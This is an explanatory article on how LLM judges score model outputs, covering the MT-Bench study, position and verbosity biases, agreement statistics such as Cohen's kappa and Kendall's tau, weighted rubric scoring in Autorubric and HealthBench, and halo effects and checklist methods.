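# How LLM judges compute verdicts: rubrics, decomposition, juries, debate and length control

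## How a language model reaches a verdict, and how judges are tested

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares text written by other models. Developers use judges when no program can check the answers. A summary or a piece of travel writing, for example, has no single correct wording, and human readers are slow and expensive. Many leaderboards now rely on LLM judges, and companies use them for routine checks on their own products.

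In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice and gave it its first systematic test. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on subjects from roleplay to coding, and collected answers from six chatbots. They compared GPT-4's judgments of those answers with about 3,000 votes, most from graduate students. They also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better answer. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but it also made systematic mistakes, and a lot of later work on judge design is meant to correct them.

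### One evaluation from start to finish

Zheng and colleagues include an arithmetic problem among their examples. A customer buys five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. The correct total is $280, but one chatbot answered $115 and another $295.

The question is the prompt, and each chatbot's answer is a response. A script pastes both into a template with the judge's instructions. In the standard MT-Bench template, these are to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore the order and length of the responses, give a brief explanation, and finish with A or B for the better response, or C for a tie, in double square brackets. A few lines of code, called the parser, extract the letter and discard the explanation. The letter is then converted to a number, usually 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie.

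Averaging those numbers over many prompts gives a win rate for each pair of systems. To get a leaderboard, evaluators often fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every system a strength *s* and assumes that system *i* beats system *j* with probability s_i / (s_i + s_j). Some requests produce no verdict to average, because the judge refuses or its output can't be parsed. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, collected 10,000 outputs from each of five judges. Their parser failed on at most four outputs per judge, but Claude Opus 5.5 refused 76 requests.

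When GPT-4 judged responses to the bookshop question, it preferred the wrong answer, $295, and its explanation added 100, 90 and 90 to make 295. It answered 280 when the researchers asked it the question without any responses to judge, so the response it preferred had misled it.

A judge can assess the same question in different formats. In pointwise scoring, it receives one response, say the $295 answer, and gives it a mark out of ten. In pairwise comparison, it receives both answers and picks one. Scoring against a reference answer adds the figure $280 to the template, and the judge should then see that both responses are wrong. Zheng and colleagues measured how much a reference helps on ten maths questions, each judged with the responses in both orders. GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials with the standard template. That fell to 6 when the template included an instruction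 to solve the problem first, and to 3 when it included a solution that GPT-4 had written without seeing the responses.

The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly because *n* systems form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 36 for nine systems and 4,950 for a hundred. Pointwise scoring needs only one call per response, but it can miss small differences, and its scores may shift when the judge model changes. On MT-Bench, pointwise scoring did only modestly worse. GPT-4's pointwise scores, converted into preferences, matched human votes 60% of the time on first-turn questions, compared with 66% for its pairwise verdicts. When ties were excluded, both formats matched human votes 85% of the time.

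Five designs each change a different step of this sequence. Rubric scoring replaces the general instruction to assess quality with a written set of criteria. Decomposition splits the judge call into several narrow questions and combines the answers with a rule. A jury sends the same item to several judges and combines their parsed verdicts, for example by majority vote. Debate adds a stage before the verdict in which models exchange arguments about the responses. Length control adjusts the average, without changing the individual verdicts, to estimate the result if the responses had been equally long.

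### Four biases and the position swap

A judge has position bias when its preference depends on the order of the responses. Zheng and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan and chose whichever came first, each time praising the winner as more detailed. They also generated pairs of similar answers from a single model and had three judges compare each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%.

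Verbosity bias is a preference for longer responses that are no better, such as a list that makes every point twice in different words. Style bias is a preference for formatting, such as headings and bullet points, when the content is the same. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour outputs of its own model or model family. It is the hardest to establish, because a model's own responses may be better. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 favoured its own responses more than human voters did, but they considered their data too limited to call this a bias.

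One way to measure all four biases is to build pairs of responses that should tie. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tests position bias with identical texts, verbosity bias with padded texts, style bias with marked-up and plain versions, and self-preference with answers from different model families. The bias score is the probability that the judge picks the response the bias would favor, minus the probability that it picks the other one. A score of 0 means the judge favors neither response, and 1 means it always picks the one the bias would favor.

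The usual remedy for position bias is the position swap. The evaluator asks the judge twice, reversing the order the second time, and records a win only if the same response wins both times. Otherwise the result is a tie, as in the etiquette comparison. This doubles the number of calls. Randomising the order and asking once avoids the extra calls and cancels the bias in a large average, but the bias can still affect any single verdict.

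Swapping the order of the responses stops position from deciding a winner, but it doesn't show which response was better. After swapping, the five judges in Han and Kim returned ties on 12% to 22% of items, although every human voter in that sample had picked a side. Some of those ties are surely right, since a voter may have chosen on a whim, but others may hide a real difference. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, found this problem with another remedy, an instruction to ignore citation formatting. They built 100 pairs in which both responses had the same correct final answer, but the one with citations had a gap in its evidence. Two human annotators both preferred the complete response in 91 of the pairs. As the instruction grew stricter, judges stopped rewarding the citations, but they also began to call ties on pairs where the annotators saw a clear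 winner. The judges' accuracy on plainly wrong answers stayed at 93% or higher, so a test on easy cases would have missed these ties.

Swapping the order also does nothing about the other three biases. A judge that always picks the longer response, even when the extra length is padding, will pick the same one in both orders and pass the swap test.

### Comparing a judge with people

The simplest test is raw agreement, the share of items on which judge and human give the same verdict. On first-turn MT-Bench questions, GPT-4 agreed with human labellers 85% of the time, and the labellers agreed with each other 81% of the time. Those figures exclude ties, including those recorded when the judge contradicted itself after the answers were swapped. With ties counted, Zheng and colleagues found 66% agreement between GPT-4 and the labellers, and 63% among the labellers.

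Two raters who guess will also agree on some items. Cohen's kappa subtracts that baseline:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random while keeping their own label frequencies. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. With three equally common labels, p_e is one third, so GPT-4's 66% agreement gives a kappa of (0.66 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.49.

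The correction bites harder when one label dominates. Suppose a human and a judge each pass or fail the same 100 responses:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Human passes | 84 | 6 |
| Human fails | 6 | 4 |

They agree on 88 responses. Each of them passes 90%, so p_e = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. The modest kappa reflects a real weakness, because the judge caught only four of the ten responses that the human failed. A judge that passed everything would have higher raw agreement, at 90%, but a kappa of 0.

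Kappa can also understate agreement. When nearly every item has the same label, a few disagreements between careful raters bring kappa close to zero, which is why Zhao and colleagues reported other coefficients for their annotators.

For numerical scores, researchers often report a correlation instead. Correlation ignores constant offsets, so a judge that scores every response one point lower than a human does still correlates perfectly with that human. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges both ways. Thirty-six reached a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those also passed a comparison based on kappa. The humans' agreement with each other on that measure averaged 0.80.

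Many users of judges care more about the order of the leaderboard than about single verdicts. Rank correlation measures how closely two leaderboards agree on that order. One such measure, Kendall's tau, is the number of pairs of systems that both leaderboards put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Nine systems form 36 pairs, so if the leaderboards disagree on two of them, tau is (34 − 2) / 36 = 0.89.

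A judge can often disagree with individual human votes and still rank systems much as humans do. Han and Kim had their judges re-evaluate 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine systems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a kappa of only 0.30 with the individual votes, yet its leaderboard matched the human one with a tau of 0.89. Individual votes are noisy, but averaging largely cancels the errors unless they all lean the same way. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 ranked the older Claude Opus 4 fourth of nine, while human voters ranked it seventh. GPT-6 Luna, which ran with its reasoning turned off, reversed 15 of the 36 pairs of systems, for a tau of 0.17. Han and Kim had preregistered a prediction that the median tau would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.67. More verdicts from the same judge would not have fixed these rankings. On 8 of the 23 pairs with a clear human preference, Opus 5.5 did not settle on the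 human choice at any sample size they tried.

A poor judge can also reach a high rank correlation, partly because very weak systems are easy to rank and raise the figure. When *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) removed the bottom 15 of 75 search systems from an earlier comparison, tau fell from 0.89 to 0.84. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) gives a more extreme example. After an initial 256 human judgments, a baseline marked every remaining document irrelevant without reading it. Its labels agreed with human labels less often than chance would predict, yet the resulting ranking of search systems still reached a correlation of 0.70. Fitting a ranking to the verdicts can also hide problems. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) found near-perfect stability in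 rankings even though the judges' own criterion scores often failed to explain the verdicts used to build them.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, applied several of these measures to 21 judges from nine providers, collecting about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, 350 items from JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct, and 2,981 pairs of preferred and rejected responses from RewardBench. They suppressed or limited reasoning in the models that have it, so the results may not apply to judges that reason before answering.

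RewardBench's standard loader always puts the preferred response in slot A. When the human label is always A, observed agreement and chance agreement both equal the share of items on which the judge answers A, so kappa is 0 for every judge, good or bad. Norman and colleagues fixed this by randomising the order, and then obtained kappas between 0.62 and 0.90.

On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points below its raw agreement. A judge with 85% agreement typically had a kappa near 0.48. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement of about one third, but at that baseline, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. Their agreement figure leaves out items that humans labelled as ties, while their kappa apparently includes them. At the same baseline, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement, close to the 66% that GPT-4 scored in 2023 with ties counted.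 Roughly half of the gap therefore seems to come from ties and the other half from chance. The 85% figure is still a poor guide to how a judge performs on the full set of items, which includes close calls.

These are the results for five of the judges. Repeatability (test–retest reliability) is 1 when a judge gives identical verdicts on repeated runs. Position bias is the distance between slot A's share of wins and one half, so a judge that always picked the same slot would score 0.5.

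| Judge | Agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Repeatability, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.977 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.848 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.958 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.841 | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.954 | 0.057 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.825 | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.988 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.810 | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.992 | 0.192 |

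The ranking of the judges changed with the benchmark. Norman and colleagues give the largest move as 14 places in their summary, but their full tables show Llama 3.3 70B dropping 15, from fifth on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. Part of the change comes from close scores on MT-Bench, where all 21 judges fell between 0.38 and 0.51 and a difference of less than a point can change a rank. Llama's drop is too large to explain this way, since it was two points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on MT-Bench and 59 behind on JudgeBench. MT-Bench labels record which answer people liked, while JudgeBench labels record which was right, and a judge that is good at predicting one is evidently not always good at predicting the other.

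Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study and also had the strongest position bias. Reversing the order of the responses changed 19% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 37% on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same combination in milder form, and no other judge had both repeatability above 0.95 and position bias above 0.10. High repeatability doesn't imply bias, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was repeatable and had almost no position bias. But repeatability doesn't show whether verdicts are right, because a judge that always picked the response in slot A, whatever the text, would be perfectly repeatable.

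The size of a position bias depends on the test that measures it. Soumik found a bias of at most 0.04 in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a scale that doubles the figure for the same lean when there are no ties. The figure is probably low because the test used identical responses. A judge can recognise two copies of the same text and call a tie, so the bias shows up only when the texts differ and the choice is close.

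A judge can be consistent without being valid. In Han and Kim, Flash-Lite gave the same verdict in all three runs on every repeated item, but its kappa against human votes was 0.30. The distinction applies to human labels too. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated on the same four qualities. Depending on the quality, one judge's scores correlated between 0.43 and 0.61 with the experts' ratings and between 0.03 and 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated above 0.6 with the average of the others', so they were not guessing. But their ratings varied with the news article and hardly at all with the system that had summarised it, and the experts' ratings predicted them no better than the judge's scores did. Moving from a judge with 0.5 billion parameters to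 one with 32 billion raised the average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but left the correlation with the crowdworkers close to zero.

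## Scoring against a written rubric

The MT-Bench instructions name qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy but don't define what counts as helpful or how much a factual error should lower the score, so the judge may apply different standards to different responses. A rubric sets these standards in advance, and the judge applies the same criteria, often with scales and weights, to every response. The idea comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to grade essays.

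### The parts of a rubric

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric describes overall quality and leads to a single score. An analytic rubric has separate scores for dimensions such as accuracy and clarity. An atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no statements, so the judge decides only whether each one is true of the response.

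*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents open-source software for analytic rubrics, which can mix binary, ordinal and nominal criteria. A binary criterion is either met or unmet. An ordinal criterion has ordered levels, such as unclear, somewhat clear and very clear, with values of 0, 0.5 and 1. A nominal criterion has unordered categories. Response length can be scored this way, with 0 for "too brief" and "too verbose", which are different faults, and 1 for "just right".

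Each criterion should measure one thing, a principle Rao and Callison-Burch borrow from educational testing. If a criterion asks whether a response is accurate and well written, the judge has no good answer for a response that is only one of the two. Level descriptions should also refer to something observable. Two graders can easily agree on whether an essay cites at least three peer-reviewed sources, but may disagree on whether it shows excellent research.

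Criteria can have weights, and a negative weight makes a criterion a penalty. For a penalty, "met" means the response contains the fault. A judge that associates "met" with quality can misapply this, so Autorubric's prompt explains the difference. It also instructs the judge not to apply the penalty when a response mentions a bad practice only to warn against it.

### Reading a score from the judge

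For a binary criterion, the parser only has to find the word "met" or "unmet". Ordinal scales are harder to use well. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) had GPT models score texts from 1 to 5 on qualities such as coherence. People defined each quality, and the model turned the definition into a list of evaluation steps before scoring. They found that one digit, such as 3, often dominated the scores, and that the models gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. As a result, many responses of different quality tied.

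Their solution uses the probabilities behind the digit. Before a language model writes a token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. G-Eval multiplies each possible score by its probability and adds the results:

score = Σ p(s_i) × s_i

Suppose the judge gives a 3 a probability of 0.6 and a 4 a probability of 0.4. The score is then 3.4. If the probabilities for a second response are 0.9 and 0.1, its score is 3.1. A parser that reads only the most likely digit would record a 3 for both.

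The probabilities of the allowed scores may not add up to 1, because the judge can also assign some probability to other words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses a version of the formula that divides by their sum. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives an example on a scale from 0 to 100, where a judge assigns 60% probability to a score of 30 and 40% to a score of 40, for an average of 34. If other words had 10% of the probability, leaving 54% and 36% for the two scores, the weighted sum would fall to 30.6. Dividing by 0.9 would bring it back to 34.

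Liu and colleagues tested the method on SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings. Weighting by probability raised the Spearman rank correlation with the human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401 when GPT-3.5 was the judge, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 with GPT-4. GPT-4 did not provide token probabilities at the time, so the researchers sampled 20 scores for each summary and averaged them. Kendall's tau fell for GPT-4, from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues discount this drop because whole-number scores produce many ties, and a tied pair can't be in the wrong order.

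Probability weighting makes scores more fine-grained but doesn't correct a judge's bias. If a lenient judge puts nearly all its probability on the top two levels, the weighted average will still be too high.

### Combining the criteria

Once each criterion has a value, Autorubric computes a weighted score:

score = Σ v_i w_i / W₊

Criterion *i* has weight w_i and value v_i. The value is 1 if the criterion is met and 0 if it is not, or the value of the chosen level if the criterion uses an ordinal scale. W₊ is the sum of the positive weights. The software clips the result to between 0 and 1.

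Take a rubric for a question about treating a cold:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that antibiotics don't treat colds | 5 | met | 5 |
| Names symptoms that call for a doctor | 3 | unmet | 0 |
| Uses plain language | 2 | met | 2 |
| Recommends more than the maximum dose of a painkiller | −4 | met | −4 |

The positive weights add up to 10, so the score is (5 + 2 − 4) / 10 = 0.3. Without the dosing error it would be 0.7.

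A judge sometimes can't assess a criterion, for instance because the response refers to a missing attachment. By default, Autorubric skips such a criterion and removes its weight from the total. If the second criterion above were skipped, the score would be 3/7, or 0.43. The evaluator can instead count it as 0, which would leave the score at 0.3. Two teams with the same rubric and the same verdicts can therefore report different scores.

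An evaluator can also ask the judge to score the criteria and then give its own overall verdict, instead of combining the scores with a formula. Feuer and colleagues tested whether such verdicts follow from the criterion scores. Their judges compared responses to prompts from Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena users. In a single output, each judge rated the responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The researchers fitted regressions to predict the overall verdict from the five scores, some with squares and products of the scores as added terms. If a judge always combined its scores with the same weights, the regression would explain all the variance in its verdicts.

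It left 26% unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two open-weight models did worse, with 52% unexplained for QwQ-32B and 71% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Without reasoning, their figures rose to about 60% and 90%.

Some of this variance could be legitimate. The instructions asked judges to consider how much each criterion matters in the prompt's domain, and a single regression can't capture weights that change from prompt to prompt. But Feuer and colleagues also found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. When scores are nearly interchangeable, changing their weights should hardly change the total. The overall verdicts probably reflected something that the five scores did not. The study covers one benchmark and four older judges, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

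Computing the total with a formula closes this gap, because the score then always follows from the criteria. But a formula can't separate criteria the judge has blurred together, which is one argument for judging each criterion in its own call.

### Who writes the criteria

Experts can write a separate rubric for each prompt. OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench does this for 5,000 conversations, with 48,562 criteria in total, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. National Law Review's *HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians from 26 specialties helped define the criteria, write the rubrics and check the automatic grading.

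Each HealthBench criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. A response earns 7 points if it states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and it loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. In the part of the benchmark used in that paper, the median question had 12 criteria, and about 30% of all criteria were penalties. The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available, as in Autorubric. But in the public implementation that Inspect Evals' *HealthBench* documents, a single conversation can score below 0 and only the average has a floor, so a dangerous answer can lower the average more than an empty one.

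OpenAI validated its judge, GPT-4.1, against physicians' verdicts on whether responses met given criteria. It used macro-F1, which *ClinConsensus* (2026) also uses for Chinese medical rubrics. The F1 score for a label is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of items the judge correctly gave that label, FP is the number it wrongly gave that label, and FN is the number that should have received the label but didn't. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. Physicians marked 77% of the items as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would have about 77% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.44.

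GPT-4.1 reached 0.709. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test on 3,000 examples and got 0.707, compared with 0.681 for physicians against one another, so the judge was about as reliable as one more physician. However, the validation data cover only 34 criteria, which many conversations share. Almost every other criterion belongs to only one conversation, and the judge's accuracy on those criteria could be different.

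*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined why the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The choice of criterion explained at most 7% of the variation in disagreement, and differences in physicians' leniency also explained little. Most of the variation depended on the particular case. Physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses and split on borderline ones. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous phrasing, but they did not rise when the medical question itself was uncertain. Rewording the criteria would therefore probably settle few disagreements. Adding the missing details to the conversations might do more, although these gaps explained only about 3% of the variation.

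Existing exams are another source of expert rubrics. *Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) uses 74 questions from Brazilian judicial exams, along with the official marking schemes. Four LLM judges read the whole scheme for each question and gave each response a single mark out of ten. They ranked 23 models in almost the same order, with a concordance of 0.984 (1 would mean identical rankings). Their marks differed more, with the top model averaging 6.45 from GPT-5.1 and 7.43 from Gemini 3 Pro. A model that was shown the marking scheme before answering averaged 9.96, so the judges can recognise a response that covers the scheme. No human examiner graded the same answers, so the agreement between judges does not show that their marks were right.

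Writing a rubric for every prompt takes a lot of expert time. A fixed general rubric avoids that work, but it contains no facts about any particular question. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) used one ten-part rubric for 596 German law cases and gave the judge a reference solution for each case. The parts ranged from identifying the legal issues to correct formatting, and their different weights added up to 100 points. Seven parts that follow the steps of a German legal opinion carried 90 of those points, and scoring on those seven alone ranked the systems in the same order as the full rubric.

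Nagl and colleagues compared the judge with human graders on 45 solutions, each with three blind reviews, and found a correlation of 0.76 and a kappa of 0.60. Human graders of law exams also disagree widely with each other. In an earlier German study that Nagl and colleagues cite, 23 graders marked the same 15 exams on a scale from 0 to 18, and the highest and lowest grades for an answer were 6.5 points apart on average.

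A language model can also write the rubric. *GAPS* (2025) describes a system that derives medical criteria from clinical guidelines, so each criterion has a source. Criteria that a model writes without such a source may reflect its own preferences. G-Eval showed signs of a similar problem, even though people defined its criteria. Liu and colleagues compared summaries by freelance writers with summaries by GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 scored the GPT-3.5 summaries higher on average even where people preferred the human ones. They suggest that the model may apply the same idea of quality when it writes and when it judges. They also warn that the human preferences were very inconsistent, so some of the apparent bias may be noise in the labels.

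### How accurately judges apply the criteria

To test different types of criteria side by side, Rao and Callison-Burch built CHARM-100, a set of 100 chatbot conversations with reference labels for six criteria. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash:

| Criterion | Type | Exact match | Within one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | binary | 87% | |
| Response length | nominal | 81% | |
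| Naturalness | ordinal | 58% | 93% |
| Satisfaction | ordinal | 42% | 85% |
| Specificity | ordinal | 40% | 86% |
| Helpfulness | ordinal | 38% | 85% |

The figures for ordinal criteria are higher when near misses count as agreement, which is expected because two raters choosing at random on a four-level scale would be within one level of each other 62.5% of the time. The 87% for factual accuracy should be compared with 72%, the score for approving every response, since 72 of the 100 responses were accurate. The judge approved 70 of the accurate responses, but also 11 of the 28 inaccurate ones.

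Most of the errors on the ordinal criteria came from leniency. The judge gave 61 responses the top label for satisfaction, compared with 19 in the reference labels. Of the 28 responses that should have been "somewhat satisfied", it rated 27 "very satisfied". Overall, its scores were 0.17 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. They still correlated at 0.81 with the reference scores, so the judge could distinguish poor responses from good ones, but it rarely distinguished good from excellent.

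The judge still missed most overlong responses when length was a named criterion. It correctly labelled 14 of the 20 responses that were too brief but only 2 of the 14 that were too verbose, and it labelled most of the others "just right".

A language model wrote both the conversations and the reference labels. A second round of labelling on half of the set agreed with the first at an average kappa of 0.69, so some of the judge's apparent errors may come from debatable labels. The set has only one binary criterion, so it can't show that binary criteria are more reliable in general, because factual accuracy may be easier to judge than helpfulness.

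Another test by Rao and Callison-Burch suggests that a judge can be more lenient with some systems than with others, which could change their ranking. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded reports from three AI research tools against 931 criteria written by AI researchers. Gemini's scores were higher than Claude's by 0.15 for OpenAI's tool, 0.12 for Google's and 0.04 for xAI's. Both judges put Google's tool first, but its lead over OpenAI's was statistically significant only with Claude as the judge. HealthBench scores also depend on the judge. When Inspect Evals ran the benchmark with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo was 0.10, compared with 0.16 in OpenAI's results.

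Worked examples are one way to show a judge how strict to be. Rao and Callison-Burch tested them on RiceChem, a set of 1,240 student answers to four university chemistry questions, which teaching assistants had graded on 27 binary criteria. Without examples, Gemini 3 Flash matched the teaching assistants on 78.0% of 819 decisions. With five graded answers in the prompt, chosen to balance met and unmet verdicts, agreement rose to 80.7%. Adding the examples corrected 54 decisions and made 32 correct ones wrong. In a separate run, agreement was 80.0% with five examples and 80.8% with 20.

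On CHARM-100, removing the examples lowered exact agreement by 0.6 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.7 for GPT-5.4 nano, and raised it by 2.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. The choice of judge mattered far more. With examples, the three models scored 60%, 51% and 19%. Each setup ran only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

Ambiguous wording can make even a capable judge score answers wrongly, as one RiceChem criterion shows. Students could get credit for fully explaining how potential energy relates to ionisation energy, or about half as much for a partial explanation. On the partial criterion, the judge agreed with the teaching assistants only 16% of the time, well below chance. The assistants seem to have used that criterion only for answers that had not earned full credit. But a full explanation also fits the words "partially explains" when the criterion is read alone, and a judge that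 reads it that way will award both sets of points. A clearer criterion would state that it applies only when the explanation is incomplete.

Developers can also train a judge to apply rubrics. A small language model trained on graded RiceChem answers reached 86.8% accuracy, compared with Gemini's 80.7%. But when its training data left out the question it had to grade, its accuracy fell to between 61% and 69%, depending on the question. Prometheus 2, an open-source judge that Kim, Suk and colleagues released in 2024, is meant to avoid this weakness. Its training covered many rubrics, so users can supply their own criteria.

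### Gaps in the rubric

A rubric holds every response to the same standard. A judge with a rubric for the cold question has to check each response for warning symptoms. In SAGE, a benchmark of judge consistency, judges contradicted themselves less when they used one fixed rubric per question. But qualities that the rubric omits have no effect on the score.

Agnoli and colleagues encountered this limit when they used HealthBench to grade Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results. Some rubrics penalized a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, and 22% of the overviews graded with those rubrics made the claim. A harmful claim that no physician had anticipated would not have lowered the score. The researchers also checked the overviews' citations and estimated that the cited pages supported only 57% of the statements that cited them. An overview's accuracy score on the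 rubric was unrelated to how well its sources supported it, so the rubric alone would not have revealed the weak sourcing.

Weights can also produce results that nobody intended. In the cold example, a response that meets all three positive criteria but recommends an overdose scores 0.6, while one that makes no error but leaves out the point about antibiotics scores 0.5. Whether that order is right depends on how bad the overdose is, and the −4 may have been chosen without careful thought about that. *GAPS* makes this criticism of HealthBench, whose physicians set the points without a stated rationale for ranking one criterion above another.

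A criterion such as "the response is accurate" gives the judge no facts to check against. A more specific criterion can supply some, as the one about antibiotics does. For any other claim in the response, the judge has to rely on its own knowledge or a reference answer.

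## Judging each criterion in a separate call

A judge can apply a rubric jointly or separately. In joint judging, one call contains the response and the whole rubric, and the judge gives a verdict on every criterion. In separate judging, each call contains the response and one criterion, so a rubric with ten criteria needs ten calls. Joint judging takes less compute, but when the judge writes each verdict, its context also contains the other criteria and its earlier verdicts. These can change a verdict that should depend only on the response and the criterion being judged.

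### The halo effect

Research on human raters provides one argument for separate calls. In the halo effect, which Thorndike described in 1920, a general impression influences ratings of particular qualities. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) notes that this occurs even when there is good evidence that the qualities are independent. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) found signs of the effect in crowdworkers, whose scores varied less when they rated several criteria together.

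An LLM judge that gives an essay's argument a high score may also score its grammar too high (a halo effect). *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites evidence that judges often confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance. But a high correlation between scores on different criteria doesn't prove a halo effect, because good writers tend to do well on most criteria. The correlations above 0.93 that Feuer and colleagues found could partly reflect real quality.

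Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate the two. Twelve judges scored 977 Brazilian exam essays on five official competencies, with all five scored in the same call. A statistical model then predicted each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency. If a judge's scores for an essay's grammar and argument are both higher than predicted, something other than general quality may be raising them together. Sunkavalli subtracted the predicted scores from the actual ones and measured halo as the average correlation between competencies in what remained. It ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. In a follow-up with the six cheapest judges, scoring each competency in its own call cut the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16, with reductions for five of the six.

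Trained human raters may show at least as much halo as LLM judges. Sunkavalli compared the two on the same English essays. On one set, the median judge had a halo of 0.19, while the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On another, the median judge had 0.37 and the human raters had 0.53 and 0.59. An earlier comparison across different essays had suggested the opposite, so Sunkavalli considers the question open. The follow-up measured only the correlation between scores, so it doesn't show that separate calls made the scores more accurate.

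Even when each criterion gets its own call, the judge reads the whole response, so its general impression can still affect the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested judges on 1,000 HealthBench conversations by reversing the meaning of the criterion and leaving the response unchanged. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped for only 17% of the responses written by Gemma and 32% of those written by LLaMA. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, because a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote them. But a judge that relied mostly on its general impression would also flip few of its verdicts.

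### Checklists of yes-or-no questions

Checklist methods ask narrower questions to try to make verdicts depend less on impressions. In *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), people first divide a broad quality into parts. They divide fluency, for example, into formatting, grammar, completeness and readability. They then write a yes-or-no question for each part, such as whether all words are spelled correctly. GPT-4o adds variations and more specific questions, then removes any that are redundant or irrelevant. The score is the share of questions the judge answers yes.

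In one example, a chatbot discussing a concert so bad that audience members sued the band says it thinks the concert was "really cool". The judge answered yes to seven of eight questions about naturalness and no to the one about staying on topic, for a score of 0.88. Human raters gave the reply full marks for naturalness, while G-Eval gave it 2 out of 5.

Lee and colleagues tested 12 judges on news summaries and chatbot dialogues. They measured agreement between the judges with Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two raters. On the summaries, agreement rose from 0.19 with G-Eval to 0.48 with CheckEval, and from 0.16 to 0.67 among the three largest open-weight judges. On the dialogues, it rose less, from 0.34 to 0.45, and hardly at all among the small judges. The paper's headline figure is an average gain of 0.45, which seems to come from another coefficient, Krippendorff's alpha, by which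 agreement between judges using G-Eval was close to zero.

Agreement with people improved less consistently. On the summaries, the rank correlation between GPT-4o's scores and human ratings rose from 0.32 to 0.50, but GPT-4 Turbo's rose only from 0.51 to 0.52. On the dialogues, Mistral-Small's fell from 0.58 to 0.47. The comparison somewhat favours CheckEval, because Lee and colleagues ran G-Eval with one score per text, without the averaging that makes its scores finer-grained.

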